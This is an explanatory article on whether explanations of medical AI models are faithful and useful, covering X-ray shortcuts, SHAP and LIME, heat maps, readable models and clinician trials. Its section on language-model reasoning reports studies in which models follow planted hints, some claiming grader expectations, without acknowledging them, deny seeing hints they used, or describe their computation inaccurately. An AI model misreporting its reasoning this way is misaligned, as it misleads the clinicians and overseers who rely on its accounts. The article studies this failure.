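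To test whether the imbalance was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the original hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one, the model did better on images from the original hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Because the researchers set the imbalance themselves, this result comes from an intervention and is stronger evidence than the comparison in the table. They still could not identify all the differences between the hospitals' images.

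DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models which seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately were also relying on confounders and failed at new hospitals. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and it can be very hard to see. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, alone can act as one. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that passing a test at another hospital doesn't prove that a model is detecting the disease itself, because the shortcut may work there too if the hospitals have similar practices.

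### Do newer models still take shortcuts?

AI models do rely on shortcuts, although the evidence is stronger for some shortcuts than for others. A well-known example involves pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat by putting a drain in the chest. A model can do well on past X-rays by recognising the drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier neural network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. The network therefore did worse on the group that includes undiagnosed patients, for whom a doctor would most need its help.

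Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical text, by attaching simple classifiers to its internal layers. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Confidence rose in the later layers in a way that fits reliance on drains, but the researchers urge caution because three of the five images they inspected were labeled as having no drain when they had one. Such errors could hide a real gap or make its size hard to measure.

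*RoentMod* (2025) used a more direct test. Its software adds one abnormality to a normal chest X-ray, and the researchers check what else changes in a diagnostic model's predictions. In every model they tested, adding one finding changed the predictions for all the others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the prediction for a hernia. Some diseases occur together, and the software may alter more of the image than intended, so not every change is a mistake. But both large general-purpose models in the test tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the software had added. For the emergency doctor, that would bias predictions towards heart failure (B) in any patient with something else wrong on the scan.

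Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, can rely on shortcuts in the question. Asadi (2026) reports in *Mirage* that a model ranked first on a standard set of chest X-ray questions without being given any X-rays. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite answer and asked the same yes-or-no question. A model that answered from the image should have changed every answer it had got right. Four systems that did use the image kept about half of their correct answers, one other system answered "yes" whatever the image, and another changed its answers but not in line with the images' labels. The models' confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the image, so a doctor couldn't have used it to tell which answers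 came from the X-ray.

If the wording of the questions predicts most of the answers, a model that ignores the image will have almost as low a training penalty as one that uses it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that more training on the same kind of data can't separate the two. In its ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image, though some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. The image raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one area and 77 in another.

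### Two questions that both begin with "why"

When the doctor asks "Why pneumonia?", he or she may want to know what caused the model to output "pneumonia". Researchers answer that question by changing the model's inputs or internal parts and watching the output, as Lotfinia and colleagues did when they swapped the X-rays. Or the doctor may want to know what makes the diagnosis true, or at least what in this woman's body points to it.

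A faithful answer to the first question can be useless as an answer to the second. Suppose the hospital X-rays its frailest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image, and many of these patients have pneumonia. A model could then learn to add, say, 0.7 to the margin when the mark is present. Without her fever, the woman in the linear model example had a margin of −0.4, which meant a 60% probability of heart failure. With the mark, her margin would be +0.3, and the model would favour pneumonia with a probability of 57%.

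An explanation that lists the mark at +0.7 is faithful to the model, because removing the mark would change the answer. But the choice of machine did not affect her lungs. At this hospital, the mark does indicate that somebody thought she was too frail to get up. The doctor can already see that she is frail, and may count it twice.

| Fact about the patient | Did it affect the model's output? | Does it bear on the diagnosis? |
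|---|---|---|
| Fever | Yes | Yes, because pneumonia causes fever |
| The portable machine's mark | Yes | Only through the hospital's habits |
| She stopped taking her heart tablets last week | No, nobody entered it | Yes, it points to heart failure |

Pneumonia causes fever, so fever is a causal reason to believe a pneumonia diagnosis, even though it doesn't make the diagnosis true. The disease will still cause fever if the hospital buys new machines or changes which patients it X-rays in bed.

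The two questions remain different even when a model is readable. Caruana and colleagues write that their models explain their own predictions accurately but are still based on correlation, and that people are tempted to interpret them causally because they are easy to read. They add that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves for other features correlated with it. The +1.2 for fever therefore depends partly on which other findings the model includes. Methods that give each input a share of the output address only the question about the model, and they may not describe the model accurately.

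### What people want when they ask why

Oxygen and a spark are both causes of a fire, but people usually explain the fire by the spark. The philosopher Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that this is because most why-questions contain a hidden comparison, asking why one thing happened rather than another. A farmer may explain a famine in India by the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to store food. The drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than last year, and the lack of stores explains why it happened in India rather than in another country that also had a drought. The two people are answering different questions, and the official's answer also names something a government could change.

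Lipton holds that an explanation of a contrast must cite a cause that made the difference between the event and the alternative, which philosophers call the foil. In one of his examples, Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains this contrast only if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain the contrast. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes an earlier statement of the same condition, in which the history of the foil must lack anything corresponding to the cause.

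The same test is useful in diagnosis, although Lipton's examples go from causes to effects and a diagnosis goes from effects back to a cause. Breathlessness is no reason to choose pneumonia over heart failure, because both cause it. Breathlessness could make up an equally large share of a model's scores for both conditions, and an explanation that showed only its share of the pneumonia score would look informative without helping to distinguish them.

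Lipton also argues that explaining one outcome isn't generally enough to rule out the other, because the two are often compatible. The breathless woman can have pneumonia and heart failure at once, so good evidence of infection in her lung doesn't show that her heart is fine. Lipton leaves open what to say when there are several differences and some conflict, as her fever and swollen legs do by pointing to different diagnoses.

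In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes chosen from many. They find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a cause comes with them, so many would not accept "most patients with these findings had pneumonia" as an explanation. They also want a stable understanding that lets them predict and control what happens next.

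A contrast can make an explanation much shorter. In Miller's example, software sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, wings, eyes and stingers. A full account of why something is a beetle would need all of these, but six legs are enough to explain why it is a beetle and not a spider. However, people often don't say which alternative they have in mind. If the emergency doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, an explanation of why the model predicted pneumonia rather than heart failure doesn't tell the doctor why it predicted pneumonia rather than a clot.

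*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanations are contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories could deal with contrasts anyway. Miller cites others who say that people ask plain why-questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something surprises them. The dispute matters little here, since a doctor choosing between two treatments already has a contrast. A more serious limitation is that this research is mainly about which explanations people ask for and find convincing. Only trials can show whether such explanations help clinicians catch errors.

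### When an association is enough

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. But some treatments based on convincing causal theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers also hoped that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took them got more cancer than those who didn't.

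On this view, a hospital should judge a model mainly by its proven accuracy at the specific task it will do. Choosing a less accurate model because it comes with reasons would mean more missed diagnoses, and the reasons might still be wrong. Doctors' judgments also often rest on experience they can't fully put into words. Even the asthma model accurately predicted who would die under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different question.

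This is a good argument against demanding a mechanism, but observing an association is still no substitute for testing an intervention. People gave patients aspirin and found that it relieved pain, and trials overturned the case for radical mastectomy by assigning patients to different operations. In both cases doctors learned what a treatment would do without knowing why. The pneumonia records provided no such evidence about sending asthmatics home.

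A statistical association is enough for a forecast as long as the process that produced the records continues. That process can change when a decision based on the forecast affects the outcome, as when a prediction of survival leads a hospital to withhold the care that kept people alive. The emergency doctor mostly avoids this problem because the woman has pneumonia, heart failure or both before the model runs, and accepting its answer doesn't change which. Association would be less reliable for predicting how she will do on antibiotics, because doctors chose which past patients received them.

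The other way is that conditions change, which a diagnostic model has no protection against. The hospital might buy a new scanner, start using the portable machine for everyone, or take in patients from a nursing home that has closed. If all patients had the machine's mark, the mark would no longer help identify frail patients, but the model would still add 0.7 to every margin. That would turn a 60% probability of heart failure into a 57% probability of pneumonia for any patient with the same findings as the woman without a fever, and the doctor's screen wouldn't show that anything had changed.

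## What do explanation methods report, and is it true of the model?

If the doctor could see that the portable machine's mark had added 0.7 to the margin, they could discount it. Most explanation software tries to provide this sort of information by running the finished model on altered inputs, or by measuring how the output responds to tiny changes, rather than by tracing the model's neurons. It then turns the results into numbers, pictures or example patients. Researchers call these explanations post-hoc because the software produces them after the model has given its answer. The model would work the same way without them.

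### A number for each finding

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). Both work on any model that accepts test cases.

LIME uses a linear model to approximate the original model for records similar to one patient's. The software makes many altered copies of the woman's record, runs the original model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the predictions. Copies that are more similar to her record count for more in the fit. The explanation is each feature's contribution to that sum. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used 5,000 copies per case and kept the ten features with the largest contributions.

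The two-unit network from earlier takes four yes-or-no findings, so there are 16 possible patients and LIME can try them all. The fitted weight for fever is 1.7 if all 16 count equally, but 2.6 if only the woman and the four patients who differ from her in one finding count. Her own margin also falls by 2.6 without the fever. Whoever sets up LIME has to choose how similar to her a patient must be to count, and that choice changes the explanation.

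SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with none of the patient's findings and adds them one at a time, noting how much each changes the output when it arrives. A finding's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In this formula, n is the number of findings, v(S) is the model's output when it has only the findings in the set S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out finding i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the findings in which exactly the findings in S come before i.

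For the woman, the network's Shapley values are +1.73 for the fever, +1.33 for the shadow, −1.47 for the legs and −0.80 for the marker. Apart from rounding, they add up to her margin of 0.8, whereas the effects of removing her findings one at a time added up to 1.2.

Without the fever, the network's margin is −1.8, which means an 86% probability of heart failure. A doctor who took the +1.73 as the fever's effect on this patient would instead calculate 0.8 − 1.73 = −0.93, or 72%. The 1.73 is an average over patients with different combinations of the other findings, and most of those patients are unlike this one.

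This example treats a missing finding as one the patient doesn't have. Most models can't run with a blank, so in practice SHAP often fills it with values from a background sample of other patients. Mikriukov and colleagues used 100 background cases for the models that needed them. If everyone in the sample had a fever, the fever's Shapley value would be zero, however much the model relied on it.

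### One explanation that fits two models

Suppose two models take only fever and shadow as inputs. Model 1 outputs 2 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Model 2 adds 1 for each one present.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with fever and shadow | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of fever | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of shadow | 1 | 1 |
| Output after removing the fever | 0 | 1 |

In Model 1, the fever adds 0 if it is added before the shadow and 2 if it is added after, so its average contribution is 1. In Model 2, it contributes 1 in either order. Both models therefore give the same explanation for a patient with both findings. If the thermometer is faulty, the case for pneumonia disappears under Model 1 but only halves under Model 2, and the doctor can't tell from the explanation which applies.

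Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the problem is much more general. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for some baseline. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. For models about as flexible as neural networks, the theorems show that such a method can do no better than random guessing at telling a user how the model behaves near a given patient, for instance whether a higher temperature would raise or lower the score. Completeness ties the attributions to the difference in output between the patient and the baseline, and a flexible model's output can rise or fall near the patient without changing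 that difference.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not how often. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP and a similar method on eight datasets and found results close to random guessing. They recommend deciding what one wants to know about the model and then testing the model for it directly. For example, the software can rerun this woman's case without the fever to see how the prediction changes.

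*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports an impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which only one group of features is correlated. It proposes fixing the problem by giving numbers to groups of features as well as single ones. Model 1's explanation would then be "fever and shadow together, 2", which would be clearly different from Model 2's. But four findings form 15 possible groups, and 30 form more than a billion, so software would have to choose which few to show.

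### Explaining the margin instead of one score

Explanation software often explains only the answer the model gave. Mikriukov and colleagues, for example, computed SHAP values for the predicted class alone. This can mislead a doctor who is choosing between two diagnoses. Suppose a hospital's model gives each of several diagnoses its own raw score, and the findings contribute to two of those scores as follows.

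| Finding | Score for pneumonia (A) | Score for heart failure (B) | Margin (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Shadow on one side | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Fever | +1.0 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Raised heart-strain marker | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Swollen legs | +0.1 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.2 | +0.8 |

An explanation of the pneumonia score would rank breathlessness first and list the swollen legs as weak support for pneumonia. But in the last column, breathlessness drops out and the swollen legs become the strongest evidence against the model's answer.

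Software can produce that last column with existing methods. It can calculate Shapley values for each score and subtract them, because they are linear, or it can fit LIME's weighted sum directly to the margin. A model that outputs a single probability to choose between pneumonia and heart failure needs no correction, since whatever raises the probability of one lowers the other by the same amount. With more diagnoses, an explanation of the pneumonia probability compares pneumonia with all the others at once, so the doctor has to tell the software which one to compare it with.

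### Heat maps

For a scan, the software can give every pixel a number and use the numbers to colour the image as a heat map. The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients, the other method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested, starts from a blank image, gradually fades in the real one, and adds up each pixel's effect at each step.

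A heat map shows where the score is sensitive, but not what the model found there. Colour over the lower left lung could mean that the model had detected infection, detected fluid, or learned to recognise an electrode. In an example from Rudin, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same places on a photograph of a dog, which also shows the problem with explaining one score at a time.

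Some heat maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew new heat maps at each stage. A map that reflects what a network has learned should become unrecognizable as this happens, and maps made from plain gradients did change. But maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, stayed much the same even when the upper layers were random. They traced the outlines of the object, as a simple edge detector would. A sharp outline of the lungs on a chest X-ray would look plausible to a doctor whether or not the model had learned anything about pneumonia.

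### Altered patients and past patients

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the case that gets a different answer. The software searches for a small change that turns the margin negative. For the woman and the two-unit network, removing the fever lowers the margin from 0.8 to −1.8, and removing the shadow instead lowers it to −1.2. Each change removes only one finding, so if the software shows only one counterfactual, the doctor won't see an equally good one.

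*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of explanation and credits only counterfactuals with answering "why not?" questions. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) It also calls counterfactuals inherently faithful, because the software accepts one only after running the model and confirming that the answer changes. An accepted counterfactual is therefore true of the model, but it may not be informative about the patient.

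One counterfactual is enough to show that a certain change matters, but showing that other changes don't matter is harder because the software has to rule out every combination of them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a method that calculates a value the margin cannot fall below while chosen inputs vary within set limits. If that value is positive, no such variation can change the answer. On a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements, the method proves that five of the measurements can shift together by up to 0.6 without changing the answer. For three others, it finds shifts that change the answer once they are free to move as well. It runs out of time on the last one and labels it unknown. Time limits are unavoidable because the calculation takes exponentially long in the worst case, but the method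 found counterfactuals for networks with hundreds of thousands of units.

Software can also show the doctor similar past patients and their diagnoses, but usually nothing guarantees that those patients influenced the prediction. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes the connection exact by changing a model's last step, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known answers for past cases. If past pneumonia patients had 62% of the weight and heart failure patients had 38%, the doctor would see 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.38 for heart failure. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as other models of their type.

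This is more useful when the weight is spread over fewer past cases, because a doctor could look through five but not 5,000. Miftachov and colleagues report a measure of this spread for their models. The network's earlier layers still determine which patients count as similar, and a doctor can't read those.

### How much of the model does an explanation capture?

One way to test an explanation is to see whether the model's predictions can be reconstructed from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, collect a method's attributions for many cases and draw a curve for each feature, showing its typical contribution at each value. For each new case, they add up the contributions read from the curves and compare the total with the model's output. The score, R², is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always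 giving the model's average output.

Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Shuffling the values along each SHAP curve lowered the score to −0.416, so a good score depends on what the explanation contains. LIME's contributions were too small, and rescaling each feature's curve raised LIME's score to 0.762, but SHAP's only to 0.823.

By this measure, SHAP conveys most of what these models do on average. But a sum of separate curves can't reproduce joint effects, such as Model 1's requirement for both fever and shadow. An average over thousands of cases is also a poor guide to one patient. For the woman in the two-unit network, the SHAP value for fever was a third smaller than the effect of removing fever.

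Selbæk and Hammer note from earlier work that different explanation methods routinely disagree about which features drove a particular prediction. Correlated features add to the problem. If swollen legs and a raised marker always occurred together in the records, a model could put all its weight on either one, or split it between them, and make the same predictions for those records. Retraining the model could then reverse the two features' ranking in the explanation without changing any of those predictions.

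Scores meant to measure the quality of explanations can rank a worse explanation above a better one. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six such scores, including their own, ranked the intact versions higher. Three did so more than 95% of the time on average. Two others, called complexity and sparseness, did so only about a third of the time, when guessing would give half. Both favor explanations that concentrate on a few features. Such explanations are attractive to someone in a hurry, but on this evidence they are no more likely to be right.

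### Explanations are less stable when the model is unsure

Mikriukov and colleagues studied whether a model's uncertainty predicts which explanations will be unreliable. They measured the uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant data. One of their model types, a random forest, averages many decision trees, so they could measure this uncertainty by how much the trees disagreed about a case.

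Researchers sorted test cases from three datasets, on wine, beans and rice, into thirds by uncertainty and took 50 cases from each third. They then added slight random noise to the inputs and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in the same order. In all three datasets and at all three noise levels, the rankings were much less stable for the most uncertain third than for the other two.

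In a further experiment with 5,000 noisy cases per dataset, the researchers set aside the most uncertain half. Average stability rose from 0.821 to 0.937 for beans and from 0.879 to 0.965 for rice, on a scale where 1 means the ranking did not change and 0 means the old and new rankings are unrelated. For wine it rose only from 0.740 to 0.777. The wine labels are subjective quality ratings, and the model's uncertainty was more even across the wine cases.

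The researchers also took the features that SHAP rated most important in each case and replaced them with typical values. The predictions changed a lot when the model was certain and little when it was uncertain. The researchers conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful as well as less stable. The evidence that they are less faithful is weaker, because a confident prediction starts further from the decision boundary and has more room to move.

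A doctor is most likely to want an explanation when the model is unsure. Checking the model's uncertainty takes far less computing than running LIME, so software could check it first and, depending on the result, withhold the explanation or use a more thorough method, as Mikriukov and colleagues propose.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can answer "Why pneumonia?" in fluent prose. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from the model's behaviour by a fixed procedure, whereas a language model's reasons are more output from the same network. Those reasons can describe a good way to reach the answer without describing how the network reached it.

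When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that the model's explanation didn't match its computation. One set of features estimated the total at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Combining the two gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method also gives 95, but the tracing didn't show the model using it.

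Since tracing takes so long, researchers more often ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

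Young gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A separate language model classified 69.7% of these responses as acknowledging, in their written reasoning, that they relied on the hint. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, was not reliably higher for larger models, and varied with the kind of hint.

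| What the hint claimed | Responses that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

In a hospital, a referral letter may influence a language model in the same way as the professor's opinion. If the woman's family doctor has written "probably pneumonia" in the letter, the model may repeat that guess and cite the shadow and the fever as evidence. The emergency doctor would seem to have two independent opinions, but the model's would be copied from the family doctor's.

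These percentages depend on how researchers count. Young also used a method that accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining responses to a panel of judges. This raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3% and gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main test and 39% in the earlier study, but this is not good evidence that models have become more faithful, because the difference may be due to more explicit hints, updates to the model or a broader definition of acknowledgement.

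Software that shows the doctor only the final answer would leave out most acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Part of this gap may exist because the questions asked for one option, so a final answer could be very short.

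In cases cited by *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), reasoning models even denied seeing any hint in a question while using it to answer. Training does not easily solve this problem. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models could correctly identify the factors that influenced their decisions but struggled to mention them in their explanations.

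Written reasoning can still be useful. Young cites researchers who argue that it can help people monitor a model for misbehaviour even if it doesn't match the model's calculation. Some written explanations are also easy to test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has ten open models write altered inputs that should change their own answers. Anyone can run these inputs through the model to see whether the answer changes.

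### Testing claims before the user sees them

Kim and colleagues built this kind of test into FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI), a system in which a language model explains the behaviour of a different model. The language model drafts an explanation using SHAP and other tools, then splits the draft into separate claims. It tests the doubtful claims by changing the input and rerunning the model it is explaining. The system removes or rewrites claims that fail, and if a test is inconclusive, it drops the claim or states it as uncertain. For the emergency doctor, a draft might claim that the woman's fever determined the prediction, and the system would rerun her case without the fever.

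Their main experiment used 41 questions about three programs that play a survival game. One of their examples is the claim that a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. To test this, the system can delete the iron from the scene and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. For the final score, another language model used each explanation to predict what the program would do in altered situations, and the researchers then ran the program to check the predictions.

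| Explanation system | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no explanation tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no testing of claims | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review and rewrite | 18% | 0.96 |
| Dashboard showing the tools' raw output | 20% | 0.26 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

Having the language model reread and revise its own draft made almost no difference, so the gain came from testing claims against the game-playing program. Still, more than half of the predictions made from FAX's explanations were wrong. Each explanation used about 38,700 tokens, compared with 14,900 without the tests. No people took part in the evaluation.

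A second experiment suggests that such scores can partly reflect common knowledge. It used familiar tables of data on diabetes, credit and criminal records, where random guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. It could often guess what the models being explained did from common knowledge, for instance that high glucose suggests diabetes. When the researchers retrained each of those models without its most important feature, the language model's score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same at 0.71. Common knowledge explains a model well when the model behaves sensibly, so it helps least with a model that has learned something like the asthma pattern.

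### Should hospitals use models that need no separate explanation?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) says readable models differ from post-hoc methods because their explanation is an exact description of the model's logic. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, the user doesn't know which ones and can't fully trust either the explanation or the model.

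Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. One example is a short list of rules that predicts arrests about as well as the COMPAS score. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest the opposite. On their classification datasets, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, while a readable model that adds up one curve per feature had 0.900. In 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would rank about 17 more pairs correctly than the readable model. The predictions they reconstructed from SHAP had an AUC of 0.895, close to the readable model's. They argue that a user can therefore keep the black box's accuracy and use SHAP without losing much of what the readable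 model would have shown.

Their own analysis weakens this reply. They attribute the remaining gap between 0.900 and 0.917 to joint effects between features, which a sum of separate curves can't express. The SHAP curves leave out the same effects. The black box's extra accuracy therefore comes from effects the explanation doesn't cover, so it would give little help to a doctor checking one of the additional correct answers.

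A stronger readable model than theirs was also available. Explainable boosting machines, successors to the model that Caruana and colleagues used on pneumonia records, add terms for pairs of features to capture some joint effects. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) and Krishnamoorthy's *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) both compared these machines with black boxes and found almost no difference. However, *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) found a larger gap for a simple score that predicts which hospital patients will fall.

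| Task | Readable model (AUC) | Black box (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Selbæk and Hammer's classification datasets | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| Cardiovascular screening from survey answers | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Krishnamoorthy's 24 real datasets | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Falls in hospital | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Choosing a readable model therefore lowers AUC by anywhere from almost nothing to a few points, and a hospital can measure the difference before choosing. A readable model can still take a long time to read, because an explainable boosting machine can have many curves and pair tables. Krishnamoorthy's own method limits the number of parts and needs 14 to 28 times fewer than the best black boxes, but its average AUC is up to 1.4 points lower.

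All of these comparisons use tables whose columns each have a meaning. The emergency doctor's model also takes a scan as input, and a person couldn't understand a list of pixel weights, however simple the formula. For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so that a person can look at both. We can't tell from the results for tables how much accuracy such a network would lose on the woman's X-ray.

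## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

An explanation can describe the model accurately without helping the emergency doctor notice that "pneumonia" is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people predictions with and without explanations and counting the errors they catch. In most of these experiments, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The main exception is a recent trial with radiologists.

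A good experiment needs a comparison group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. If that group has no AI at all, researchers can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation made the difference. They also have to count the cases where the AI is wrong separately, because total accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 breathless patients, and doctors find the right answer whenever they catch an error. If explanations lead doctors to wrongly reject 50 fewer correct predictions but also catch 20 fewer errors, they diagnose 30 more patients correctly overall.

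| What the doctor sees | Right answers accepted (of 900) | AI errors caught (of 100) | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Prediction and explanation | 810 | 20 | 830 |

The explanation raises the doctor's accuracy by seven percentage points, but the doctor catches half as many of the AI's errors. The explanation has only made the doctor more willing to agree with the AI, which is accurate enough that agreeing more often raises the doctor's overall accuracy.

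Some studies can't show whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but its participants only ever received correct advice, so anything that made them more likely to follow it would have looked like an improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews research with clinicians and counts 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 of which found positive effects. Only six measured effects on safety, and two of those found positive effects and two found negative ones.

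### Experiments up to 2024

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people. People who saw its predictions often did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

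The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, and showed some of them its weights. When the model used only two features, seeing the weights helped people predict its output. But people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra numbers distracted them. Similarly, a doctor who sees a table of what fever and swollen legs contribute to the margin would understand the model better but might be less likely to notice what is odd about the patient.

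In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published an analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference.

The study closest to the running example is a randomised trial, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, in which 457 hospital clinicians judged the causes of respiratory failure. Each clinician judged some cases without AI, three with a standard model, and three with a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

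| Model | Change from 73% baseline, no explanation | Change from baseline, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding explanations restored about 2 of them. The uncertainty range for that effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even with explanations, the clinicians were about nine points less accurate than with no AI.

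### Lay people judging moles

Language models made it easy to add a fluent written explanation to any prediction. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with older kinds in two large experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

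The first experiment asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, which the researchers picked so that the AI was right about ten. Everyone saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, a written explanation, or nothing more.

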